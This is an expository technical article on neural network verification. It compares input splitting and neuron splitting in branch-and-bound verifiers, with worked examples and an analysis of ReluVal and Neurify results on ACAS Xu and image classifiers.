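# Combining input splitting with neuron splitting in neural network verifiers

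## Two ways to divide a verification problem

Neural network verification means proving that a network meets a requirement on every input in some region, or finding an input on which it fails. Testing cannot prove that the requirement holds, because it checks only finitely many of the infinitely many real-valued inputs in a region. A verification program, or verifier, instead computes bounds on the network's output over the whole region. These bounds are often too loose to show whether the requirement holds, so the verifier divides the problem into smaller ones for which it can compute tighter bounds. It can split the input region into smaller regions, or it can pick one neuron inside the network and treat that neuron's possible states as separate cases.

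### The property as the sign of one number

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines each layer as a function that takes the vector v from the previous layer, computes Wv + b with weight matrix W and offset vector b, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. Each entry of Wv + b is the pre-activation, z, of one neuron. A ReLU network uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), as its activation function. A ReLU is inactive when z ≤ 0 and outputs zero, and it is active when z ≥ 0 and outputs z. Wherever no neuron switches between these states, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so all the difficulty of verifying it comes from the switching.

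A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. The set of inputs is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The standard example is robustness of an image classifier, where each pixel of a given picture may change by up to some small ε and the correct class must still score higher than every other class.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) reduce all such requirements to one form in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. If the requirement on the output vector y is a single inequality c·y > b, they append a final layer that computes f = c·y − b. If several inequalities must all hold, f is the minimum of the corresponding differences, and if at least one must hold, f is the maximum. For the image classifier, f(x) is the smallest gap between the correct class's score and any other score. The result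 is still a ReLU network, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The property holds exactly when f(x) > 0 for every x in the box, and any x in the box with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. The minimum of f over the box is the margin.

Finding that minimum exactly is hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method runs in polynomial time on every instance. Verifiers instead compute a sound lower bound, which is a number L that never exceeds the true minimum, so f(x) ≥ L for all x in the box. If L is positive, the property holds, but if L is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

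### The triangle relaxation

A lower bound would be easy to compute if none of the network's ReLUs switched, because the network would then be linear. A linear function a·x + c over a box reaches its minimum at the corner where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. Verifiers therefore usually replace every ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which introduces some error.

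Suppose the verifier knows that a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0 the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0 it is always z. Either way the neuron is stable and needs no approximation. The remaining case is l < 0 < u, where the neuron is unstable. Two lower limits on its output y come straight from the definition: y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. For the upper limit, note that ReLU is a convex function, so the straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The end points are (l, 0) and (u, u). The line through them has slope u/(u − l) and passes through zero at z = l, which gives

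y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used these constraints to approximate a whole network by a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints.

The error of the upper line is its height above the true ReLU. For z ≤ 0 the true output is 0, so the error is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows from zero as z moves up from l. For z ≥ 0 the true output is z, and the error is

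u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = (uz − ul − uz + lz)/(u − l) = −l(u − z)/(u − l),

which falls back to zero at z = u. The peak is at z = 0, where both expressions equal −lu/(u − l). For a range symmetric about zero, with l = −u, that is u/2. The error vanishes as either l or u approaches zero, so a neuron that is almost stable costs almost nothing.

Interval arithmetic computes the limits l and u with the least work, by pushing each range forward through the layers independently. A tighter method treats each neuron's pre-activation as the output of a smaller network and bounds it in the same way as f. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN computes such bounds. The verifier starts from f and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with the upper line if its coefficient is negative and a lower line if it is positive. The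 lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. This leaves a linear expression in the inputs, whose value at the worst corner of the box is the bound. A pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

### The branch-and-bound loop

When the first bound is not positive, most complete verifiers for ReLU networks use branch-and-bound, a method from mathematical optimisation.

1. Put the original problem on a list of open subproblems.
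2. Take a subproblem off the list and compute a lower bound on f over it.
3. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, because the property holds there.
4. Otherwise evaluate the real network at promising points inside the subproblem. If f(x) ≤ 0 at one of them, stop and report a counterexample.
5. If no counterexample turns up, split the subproblem in two and put both parts on the list.
6. Go back to step 2. An empty list proves the property, and an exhausted time limit leaves the answer unknown.

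The proof is valid because the parts always cover the subproblem they came from. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out that this follows immediately for a ReLU, since the two cases cover every possible value of the neuron's input. The subproblems form a binary tree with the original problem at its root, and a subproblem that needs no further division is a leaf.

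Bunel and colleagues identify three choices that turn the scheme into a working verifier: which subproblem to take next, how to split it, and how to bound it. The order matters most when the property is false, because the verifier may find a counterexample early. When the property is true, every leaf needs its own proof, so the running time depends on the number of leaves and the time each bound takes. Modern verifiers reduce the time per bound by using graphics processors. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of subproblems simultaneously. It still starts splitting only if a gradient-based search for counterexamples and one bounding pass over the whole box both fail to give an answer.

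### What each split adds to the subproblem

An input split divides a box into two boxes that differ only in the limits of one input. If input i ranges from l_i to u_i in the original box, it ranges from l_i to the midpoint in one new box and from the midpoint to u_i in the other. Only the input limits change, so the same bounding code runs on each subproblem. A narrower input can narrow the pre-activation range of every neuron that depends on it, in every layer. As these ranges narrow, the relaxation errors shrink and some neurons become stable.

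The verifier still has to choose which input to split. The simplest rule is to split the box along its longest side. Another rule, which Li and colleagues generally prefer, takes the linear lower bound a·x + c from the last bounding pass and splits the input with the largest |a_i|(u_i − l_i). This is the input whose variation changes the bound most.

A neuron split creates two subproblems from an unstable ReLU with pre-activation z and keeps the input box unchanged. The ReLU's output is exactly 0 in the subproblem with z ≤ 0 and exactly z in the one with z ≥ 0, so that neuron has no relaxation error in either. Each subproblem also gains its condition on z as a constraint. For a neuron in the first layer, z is a linear function of the inputs, so the constraint cuts the box along a hyperplane, usually at an angle to its sides. For a neuron in a later layer, z depends on the inputs through earlier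 ReLUs, so the set of inputs that satisfy the constraint can have a bent boundary. The constraint is still a half-space in the variables of the relaxed problem, because z is one of those variables.

The constraint from a neuron split is harder for the bounding method to handle than a new input limit. If the method ignores the constraint, the bound is still sound but may be looser. Bunel and colleagues pass the constraint to a linear programming solver, while α,β-CROWN builds it into the backward pass. A series of neuron splits can also require states that no input produces together. The subproblem is then empty, and the verifier can discard it once it detects the conflict. Input splits never create empty subproblems. Bunel and colleagues also mention that new input limits can tighten the ranges in all layers, whereas a neuron split may not tighten those in the layers before the neuron.

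Neuron splitting has the advantage of being finite, whereas input splitting can keep halving a box of inputs indefinitely. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N combinations of ReLU states, the worst-case figure given in *Learning to Split* (2025). Once every state is fixed, Ehlers needs only a linear program to decide what remains.

### A network with two ReLUs

A small example makes the difference concrete. Take the function

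f(x) = 1 + m + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

on the box where x1 and x2 each run from −1 to 1. Call the two pre-activations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The number m is the true minimum of f, as the neuron splits below will confirm. Let m = 0.6, so that the property f(x) > 0 is true.

**Without any split.** Both pre-activations run from l = −2 to u = 2. The upper line is 2(z + 2)/(2 + 2) = z/2 + 1, and its largest error is −(−2)(2)/4 = 1. Both ReLUs enter f with a minus sign, so a lower bound on f needs only their upper lines:

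f(x) ≥ 1 + m + x1 − [(x1 + x2)/2 + 1] − [(x1 − x2)/2 + 1]

= 1 + m + x1 − x1 − 2

= m − 1 = −0.4.

The proof fails. At the centre of the box, the true value of f is 1.6, and the gap of 2 between that and the bound is the sum of the two relaxation errors. Interval arithmetic gives a much looser bound of 1 + m − 1 − 2 − 2 = m − 4 = −3.4, because it combines the lowest x1 with the highest value of both ReLUs, although no input produces all three.

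**Splitting the neurons.** Start with the first neuron. The range of z2 remains −2 to 2 in both parts, because the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have z1 = 0 and so belong to both. Where z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0:

f(x) ≥ 1 + m + x1 − 0 − [(x1 − x2)/2 + 1] = m + (x1 + x2)/2 ≥ m − 1,

with the lowest value at (−1, −1). Where z1 ≥ 0, it outputs x1 + x2:

f(x) ≥ 1 + m + x1 − (x1 + x2) − [(x1 − x2)/2 + 1] = m − (x1 + x2)/2 ≥ m − 1,

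with the lowest value at (1, 1). The split has gained nothing, and both parts go back on the list. Splitting the second neuron in each of them gives four leaves, in which f is exactly linear.

| State of z1 | State of z2 | f(x) on the leaf | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0 | z2 ≥ 0 | 1 + m + x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 1 + m − x1 | m, at x1 = 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | z2 ≤ 0 | 1 + m + x1 − (x1 + x2) − 0 = 1 + m − x2 | m, at x2 = 1 |
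| z1 ≤ 0 | z2 ≥ 0 | 1 + m + x1 − 0 − (x1 − x2) = 1 + m + x2 | m, at x2 = −1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | z2 ≤ 0 | 1 + m + x1 − 0 − 0 = 1 + m + x1 | m, at x1 = −1 |

Every leaf has the bound m = 0.6, which proves the property. The bound is also exact because f = m at, for example, the point (1, 0), which lies in the first leaf.

**Splitting the inputs.** Now cut x1 at zero instead. With x1 between 0 and 1, both pre-activations run from −1 to 2, and the upper line is 2(z + 1)/3:

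f(x) ≥ 1 + m + x1 − 2(x1 + x2 + 1)/3 − 2(x1 − x2 + 1)/3

= 1 + m + x1 − (4x1 + 4)/3

= m − 1/3 − x1/3 ≥ m − 2/3.

With x1 between −1 and 0, both run from −2 to 1, and the upper line is (z + 2)/3:

f(x) ≥ 1 + m + x1 − (x1 + x2 + 2)/3 − (x1 − x2 + 2)/3

= 1 + m + x1 − (2x1 + 4)/3

= m − 1/3 + x1/3 ≥ m − 2/3.

For m = 0.6 this is about −0.07, which improves the undivided bound by 1/3 but is still too low for a proof. Halving the range of x2 in both boxes gives four squares with sides of length 1. In each square, one neuron is stable and the other has a pre-activation z between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (z + 1)/2.

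| x1 | x2 | Stable neuron | Lower bound on f(x) | Its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | z1 from 0 to 2, active | 1 + m + x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = m + 1/2 − (x1 + x2)/2 | m − 1/2, at (1, 1) |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | z2 from 0 to 2, active | 1 + m + x1 − (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 − (x1 − x2) = m + 1/2 − (x1 − x2)/2 | m − 1/2, at (1, −1) |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | z2 from −2 to 0, inactive | 1 + m + x1 − (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 − 0 = m + 1/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 | m − 1/2, at (−1, 1) |
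| −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | z1 from −2 to 0, inactive | 1 + m + x1 − 0 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = m + 1/2 + (x1 + x2)/2 | m − 1/2, at (−1, −1) |

All four bounds equal 0.1, so this division also proves the property. Each proof took seven bound computations: one for the whole problem, two for its halves and four for the leaves.

Which method needs fewer subproblems depends on m. At m = 0.7, the first input cut is enough, giving a bound of about 0.03 on each half, while neuron splitting still needs all four leaves. At m = 0.4, the neuron proof still works but the four squares fail, and input splitting needs more and more boxes as m approaches zero.

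### Collision avoidance and image classification

Research on splitting often uses two kinds of problem, which differ mainly in their number of inputs. The kind with few inputs comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored using 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Katz and colleagues turned these prototypes into a verification benchmark. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost, determine which of the 45 networks applies. Each network has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers. Its five outputs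 are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

The properties are statements about regions of this five-dimensional space. One is that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Another is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, splits on neurons. For the first property on their list, it took about 110 hours of computation over 41 networks and timed out on the other four. It still explored far fewer than 2^300 combinations, and Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs made all the rest stable.

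*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 instances of the benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Much of this success is due to splitting. SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the same competition, searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never divides the problem. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

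Image classifiers are the other typical case. The competition's networks for handwritten digits have 784 inputs, those for small colour photographs have 3,072 or 9,408, and the largest image network has about 150,000. Halving every input once would produce 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, but for 3,072 inputs the number of boxes has 925 digits. Splitting only a few pixels helps little, since thousands of others still vary over their full ranges. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives this exponential growth as the reason why many verifiers moved to splitting ReLUs. These problems remain difficult even with neuron splitting. On a benchmark of 200 robustness questions about photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN, the best tool in 2026, solved 80%. It proved 127 properties there and SuperSimple proved none, but this comparison overstates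 the benefit of splitting, because the benchmark's designers had removed the questions that a simple bounding pass could answer.

The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, which fits the experiments of Bunel and colleagues. But a large network can have few inputs. Ladner and colleagues also list image-generating networks with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters, and a family of lattice-shaped ReLU networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. These networks are similar to ACAS Xu in number of inputs but to the image classifiers in size.

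## From ReluVal to Neurify: replacing input bisection with neuron splits

In 2018 a group at Columbia University published two verifiers for ReLU networks. The first, ReluVal, divides a problem only by cutting the input box. Its successor, Neurify, splits neurons and cuts the input box only for one kind of property. The two programs share much of their design, so comparing them is an early test of what neuron splitting adds. But Neurify also introduced a tighter relaxation, so the effects of the two changes have to be separated.

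### ReluVal: symbolic intervals and input bisection

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) starts from a weakness of interval arithmetic called the dependency problem. Its example has two inputs, x from 4 to 6 and y from 1 to 5, and two hidden neurons that compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is the first neuron minus the second, and the property to prove is that it never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic gives 11 to 27 for the first neuron and 5 to 11 for the second, so its range for the output is 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove the property. But no input produces 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6, y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only at x = 4, y = 1.

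ReluVal avoids this error by storing a symbolic interval for each neuron. A symbolic interval is a pair of linear expressions in the network's inputs, Eq_low and Eq_up, that bound the neuron's value everywhere in the box. Both hidden neurons in the example are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is exactly (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. Its range is 6 to 16, which proves the property in one pass.

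Unstable neurons break this scheme, because the ReLU of an expression that changes sign is no longer linear. ReluVal then drops the expressions and passes on plain numbers, with 0 as the lower limit and the largest possible pre-activation u as the upper one. Later layers can no longer tell how that neuron depends on the inputs. The loss is total in the two-ReLU example f(x) = 1 + m + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Both pre-activations run from −2 to 2, so ReluVal allows each ReLU any value between 0 and 2 and obtains

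f(x) ≥ 1 + m + x1 − 2 − 2 ≥ m − 4.

Interval arithmetic gave the same bound, and the triangle relaxation gave m − 1.

When the bound is too loose, ReluVal runs the real network at the midpoint of the box. If the midpoint is not a counterexample, ReluVal bisects one input and repeats the analysis on each half. More neurons are stable in the smaller boxes, so ReluVal keeps more of the symbolic expressions.

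To choose which input to bisect, ReluVal computes an interval for the derivative of the output with respect to each input. It works backwards through the weights, taking the derivative of each ReLU as 0 if the neuron is inactive, 1 if it is active and the interval [0, 1] if it is unstable. The largest absolute derivative in an input's interval, multiplied by the width of that input's range, bounds how much the output can change when only that input varies. ReluVal bisects the input with the largest product.

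ReluVal also uses the same intervals to avoid some bisections. If the output's derivative with respect to an input keeps one sign throughout the box, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases, so its extreme values lie at the two ends of the input's range. ReluVal then checks those two end values instead of bisecting the input.

Wang and colleagues tested each idea on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. Symbolic intervals made the tree of boxes 49% shallower on average and cut the running time by 99.99%. Bisecting the inputs in order of influence, instead of in a fixed order, reduced the average depth by only 11% but the time by 96%. A modest change in depth can have such a large effect because each extra level can double the number of boxes. The monotonicity check cut the time by another 17%.

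Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on 15 ACAS Xu properties, but the gains were very uneven. ReluVal needed about four hours for the first property, which Reluplex had not finished after more than five days. On the second property, ReluVal took 117,243 seconds and Reluplex took 123,420. Wang and colleagues removed two networks from the comparison on the second property because rounding errors had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples. ReluVal guards against such errors by rounding every bound outwards.

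Input bisection was much less useful for images, where each split narrows the range of only one of many pixels. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved robustness for 956 of 1,000 test images when each pixel could change by one grey level, and for 721 when it could change by two. The number fell quickly towards zero as the permitted change rose to five.

### A linear relaxation in place of plain numbers

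Neurify attacks both weaknesses. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, first changed what happens at an unstable neuron. Suppose that Eq_low ranges from l_low to u_low over the box and Eq_up from l_up to u_up. If both ranges include zero, Neurify replaces the two expressions as follows:

ReLU(Eq_low) → u_low/(u_low − l_low) · Eq_low

ReLU(Eq_up) → u_up/(u_up − l_up) · (Eq_up − l_up)

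The first formula is a lower line through the origin, and the second is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. When the two expressions coincide, as they always do in the first layer, the lines are parallel, with slope u/(u − l). Both results are linear in the network's inputs, so later layers keep part of the dependency that ReluVal discards.

This slope gives the smallest possible worst-case error for a straight lower line. The upper line's greatest height above the ReLU is d = −lu/(u − l). The lower line is exactly d below the ReLU at both ends of the range and touches it at z = 0. A line closer than d at both ends would pass above the ReLU at z = 0, so it would not be a lower bound. ReluVal's upper limit can be as much as u above the ReLU. For a range from −2 to 2, the greatest error above the ReLU falls from 2 to 1, and the bound in the two-ReLU example rises from m − 4 to m − 1.

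The new relaxation is not always tighter. Its lower line is below zero for negative z, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. When z ranges from −2 to 2, the relaxation allows outputs down to −1, whereas ReluVal's concrete lower bound is 0. Liu and colleagues note more generally that Neurify's range for a neuron does not always lie inside ReluVal's. The new relaxation helps in later layers, where terms in the same input can cancel.

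On three fully connected digit classifiers, the relaxation more than halved the average width of the output range compared with naive interval arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged over 100 images and several sizes of perturbation. The width fell from 112 to 52 on the smallest network, from 230 to 102 on the next and from 1,271 to 624 on the largest.

### Splitting a neuron with two linear programs

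Wang and colleagues call an unstable neuron an overestimated node. Their second change, directed constraint refinement, removes the relaxation error one neuron at a time.

Neurify first ranks the overestimated nodes by the derivative of the output with respect to each node's pre-activation. It gets these derivatives by applying ReluVal's backward computation of derivative intervals to the hidden neurons. The node with the largest derivative ranks first because changing its value is expected to affect the output most.

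The split divides the inputs by the sign of the chosen neuron's pre-activation Eq, so neither case needs a relaxation for that neuron. Neurify computes a new linear lower bound on f for each case. Call these bounds L0(x) and L1(x). For a classifier, each is the lower expression for the correct class's score minus the upper expression for a rival's. A linear programming solver then looks for a possible violation in each case:

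- **Inactive case:** find x in the box with L0(x) < 0 and Eq(x) ≤ 0.
- **Active case:** find x in the box with L1(x) < 0 and Eq(x) > 0.

The only unknowns are the network's inputs, whereas Ehlers's linear program also has variables for the neurons. For simplicity, the formulas above show one expression for the pre-activation, but in a deeper layer it has two, a lower and an upper. A sound inactive case then requires only that the lower expression is at most zero, and a sound active case requires only that the upper expression is positive, because every real input in each case meets that case's condition.

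If neither program has a solution, the property holds. If one does, the solution may be a real counterexample or may exist only because of the relaxation at other neurons, so Neurify runs the real network on it. If the network violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise, Neurify splits another overestimated node. The process terminates because the number of overestimated nodes is finite.

A poster on Neurify by Wang, Pei and colleagues contains a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, its two hidden neurons have the pre-activations 2x − 3y and x + 4y, and its output is the sum of their ReLUs. The property is that the output never exceeds 5.5. The second neuron ranges from 0 to 5 and is stable. The first ranges from −3 to 2, so its upper line is 2(2x − 3y + 3)/5, and before any split

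output ≤ 2(2x − 3y + 3)/5 + x + 4y = 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2.

This reaches 5.8 at (1, 1), above the limit of 5.5, but the real network outputs ReLU(−1) + ReLU(5) = 5 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the first neuron gives two cases. Where 2x − 3y ≤ 0, the output is x + 4y, which is at most 5. Where 2x − 3y > 0, the output is (2x − 3y) + (x + 4y) = 3x + y. This constraint excludes (1, 1), where 3x + y would equal 4, and keeps the output below 11/3. Both linear programs have maxima below 5.5, so this one split proves the property.

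ReluVal's first bound on this network is only 2 + 5 = 7, but ReluVal would not need to split either. The output increases with both inputs, so the monotonicity check reduces the problem to the corners of the input box. In networks with hundreds of neurons, derivatives are less likely to keep the same sign across the box, so the check applies less often.

The linear programs also supply promising inputs to test. On the three digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues ran a standard gradient-based attack on 60 properties for which Neurify had found counterexamples. The attack found 47% of the violations from 20 random starting points. Because the experiment included only properties on which Neurify had succeeded, it could not show whether the attack finds violations that Neurify misses.

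### The two changes measured separately

Wang and colleagues built an intermediate version that combined ReluVal's input bisection with Neurify's relaxation, to separate the effect of the relaxation from that of the split. They ran ReluVal, the intermediate version and Neurify on 100 images for each of the three fully connected digit classifiers, with a limit of 600 seconds. A case counted as solved if the verifier found either a proof or a counterexample.

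The new relaxation alone solved about 15% more cases on average than the original ReluVal. Switching to neuron splits as well raised the gain to "up to 65% more cases on average compared to ReluVal", a phrase that mixes a maximum with an average, so the figure is only a rough guide. The version that had the new relaxation but still bisected inputs usually timed out when the permitted change per pixel was large, which supports the explanation that bisection itself was the obstacle.

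A second experiment compared neuron splitting with no splitting. It used a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and let each pixel change by up to ε grey levels. The appendix gives the corresponding numbers of proofs and counterexamples. All entries are out of 100 images.

| ε | Timeouts, relaxation only | Timeouts with neuron splits | Proofs with splits | Counterexamples with splits |
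|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

At ε = 5, splitting cut the timeouts from 58 to 12. Neurify found only two counterexamples at this ε, so at least 44 of the 46 additional answers were proofs. At ε = 25, splitting produced 55 additional answers, all of them counterexamples. The average improvement of 18.88 images per setting, which Wang and colleagues emphasise, therefore combines two benefits. Splitting helped Neurify prove properties only in the narrow range of ε where the relaxation was slightly too loose. At larger ε, it helped mainly by producing better candidate counterexamples.

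Networks that detect Android malware provide further evidence. They have 545,334 inputs, one per possible app feature, and the property is that adding permissions to a malicious app does not make the network classify it as harmless. Neurify attempted 500 checks of this property on each of three networks, with a one-hour limit per check. Despite the large number of inputs, it finished all but 21 checks on the network with 100 ReLUs. It timed out on 41 with 210 ReLUs and on 176 with 400. All three networks have the same number of inputs, so the added difficulty came from the hidden layers.

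### The collision avoidance results

The comparison on ACAS Xu is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on the same 15 properties as ReluVal and reported that it was about 20 times faster on average. The table shows some of the results. Each time is the total in seconds for all the networks a property covers, which can be as many as 45.

| Property | ReluVal | Neurify | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
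| 1 | 14,603.27 | 458.75 | 31.83 |
| 2 | 117,243.26 | 16,491.83 | 7.11 |
| 3 | 19,018.90 | 600.64 | 31.66 |
| 7 | 9,240.29 | 563.55 | 16.40 |
| 8 | 40.41 | 33.17 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 15,639.52 | 921.06 | 16.98 |
| 11 | 27.89 | 0.62 | 44.98 |
| 12 | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Neurify was slower on only one property, which took both tools a fraction of a second, so the difference has no practical importance. The average speed-up needs more scrutiny. The 15 speed-ups in the full table have a mean of about 16, but the total time fell by a factor of about 9, from 177,844 to 19,301 seconds, because the second property accounts for most of the total and sped up only sevenfold. The ReluVal times also match those in the earlier paper to the hundredth of a second, which suggests that Wang and colleagues copied them rather than running ReluVal again. If so, differences between the computers may have affected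 the ratio.

It is also not obvious which kind of split produced Neurify's running times. In the main text, Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement on ACAS Xu to the new relaxation and do not mention the split. Their appendix, however, relates the running time of 37 ACAS Xu cases to the depth of the "directed constraint refinement search tree", where directed constraint refinement is their name for neuron splitting. Bunel and colleagues also classify Neurify as a tool that splits unstable ReLUs.

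Bak and colleagues tested Neurify in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), but their description leaves some doubt about whether it split neurons or inputs. They call it a faster version of the ReluVal algorithm, which "splits intervals based on gradient information". This phrase may describe only ReluVal, but it could also mean that Neurify still bisected inputs on this benchmark. Neuron splitting is the better-supported reading. In either case, the experiment also changed the relaxation, so it cannot show that neuron splits are better than input splits on networks with five inputs.

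Published tests confirm that Neurify was fast for its time. Bak and colleagues ran Neurify and their own verifier, nnenum, on 180 instances from the first four properties, with a limit of ten minutes for each. Only nnenum, which follows every possible combination of neuron states exactly, solved all of them, but Neurify was usually faster when it finished.

Much of that advantage came from the first property, which requires one of the output scores to stay below 1,500. On one of the networks, the score never reaches 1, so a very loose bound is enough to prove the property, but nnenum still explores every path. Without this property, nnenum was generally faster on problems that took more than about two seconds. These results are for tools from 2018 to 2020, which later verifiers have overtaken.

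### Input bisection for brightness and contrast

Neurify still uses some input splitting. Wang and colleagues also tested a steering network for self-driving cars, with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs. They checked whether the steering angle changes by less than 30 degrees when the camera image changes. Some tests let each pixel vary independently, and others changed the brightness or contrast of the whole image.

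A brightness change adds the same amount t to every pixel, so a single number describes it. Neurify cuts the range of t in half, which narrows the intervals of all 30,000 pixels at once, and then takes the lower of the two bounds:

min over [−ε, ε] = min(min over [−ε, 0], min over [0, ε]).

Ten rounds of bisection give at most 1,024 pieces, and within each piece every pixel's interval is 1,024 times narrower. The same is true of contrast, where one factor multiplies every pixel. The number of independent directions in which the input can vary thus determines how much computation input bisection needs, and this number can be far smaller than the number of input neurons.

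On ten images, Neurify proved the property for every one when the brightness could change by up to 10 grey levels. When each pixel could change independently by up to 10, it found violations for all ten. Bisection could therefore produce proofs on a network with more than 10,000 ReLUs, but these results do not compare the two methods of splitting. The property with independent pixel changes is much stronger, since a uniform brightness shift is just one of the changes it permits. For brightness shifts of up to 70 grey levels, Neurify proved three cases, refuted three and timed out on four.

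### The gradient ranking on robust networks

Neurify did badly in a later comparison. Bunel and colleagues tested several verifiers on a small convolutional digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, trained to be robust to changes in the image. They first selected the easy properties, those that a general mixed-integer programming solver could settle within 100 seconds. Neurify timed out on all of them under the same limit, as did two other neuron-splitting verifiers, Reluplex and Ehlers's Planet. BaBSR, a neuron-splitting verifier by Bunel and colleagues, outperformed the mixed-integer solver.

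All four neuron-splitting tools divide a ReLU into the same two cases, so the form of the split cannot explain the difference. Bunel and colleagues attribute it to the order in which neurons are split, arguing that Neurify's gradient scores are much less successful than BaBSR's ranking at finding an effective neuron to split.

The derivative measures how strongly a neuron affects the output, but it does not measure how much relaxation error a split would remove. Suppose the values of two neurons have the same effect on the output. If the first has a pre-activation between −0.01 and 5, the upper line of its relaxation is at most 0.05/5.01, or about 0.01, above the ReLU. If the second ranges from −5 to 5, the error can be 2.5. Splitting the second could remove about 250 times as much error, but the gradient ranking scores them equally. If the first neuron had a slightly larger derivative, Neurify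 would split it first, which would double the number of subproblems and remove almost no error.

However, the experiment does not isolate this cause. Bunel and colleagues compared complete programs, which also differed in their bounding methods and linear programming solvers. They gave each program one processor core, while Neurify is designed to distribute its linear programs over many. The perturbations were also large, ranging from 0.11 to 0.14 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 to 36 grey levels. Neurify's own tests on a convolutional classifier had produced no proofs at 15 or 25 grey levels. A cleaner test would have kept Neurify's bounds and replaced only the ranking. Bunel and colleagues did change the ranking in the direction the calculation above suggests, by including each neuron's relaxation error in BaBSR's score.

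## How input splits make neurons stable

An input split can make neurons stable by narrowing their pre-activation ranges. On the smaller box, these neurons need no relaxation or split of their own. An input split does not target any particular neuron, and a single split can stabilize many neurons or none.

### Ranges in the first layer

A neuron in the first layer computes z = w·x + b, so its largest and smallest values over a box lie at opposite corners. If Δ_i is the width of input i, the difference between them is

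width of the range of z = Σ |w_i| Δ_i.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, prove the equivalent statement that the range is centred on the value of z at the centre of the box and extends half this width to either side. The neuron is therefore stable exactly when its value at the centre is at least half this width from zero.

Halving input i shortens the neuron's range by d = |w_i|Δ_i/2, but in each half of the box only one end of the range moves. If w_i is positive, the upper limit falls from u to u − d in the lower half, and the lower limit rises from l to l + d in the upper half. The neuron becomes inactive in the lower half if u ≤ d, and active in the upper half if −l ≤ d. Both happen only if the neuron depends on no other input and switches exactly at the midpoint. Otherwise, an input split makes a given unstable first-layer neuron stable in at most one half, whereas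 a neuron split fixes its state in both. The advantage of an input split is that it affects every neuron that uses the input.

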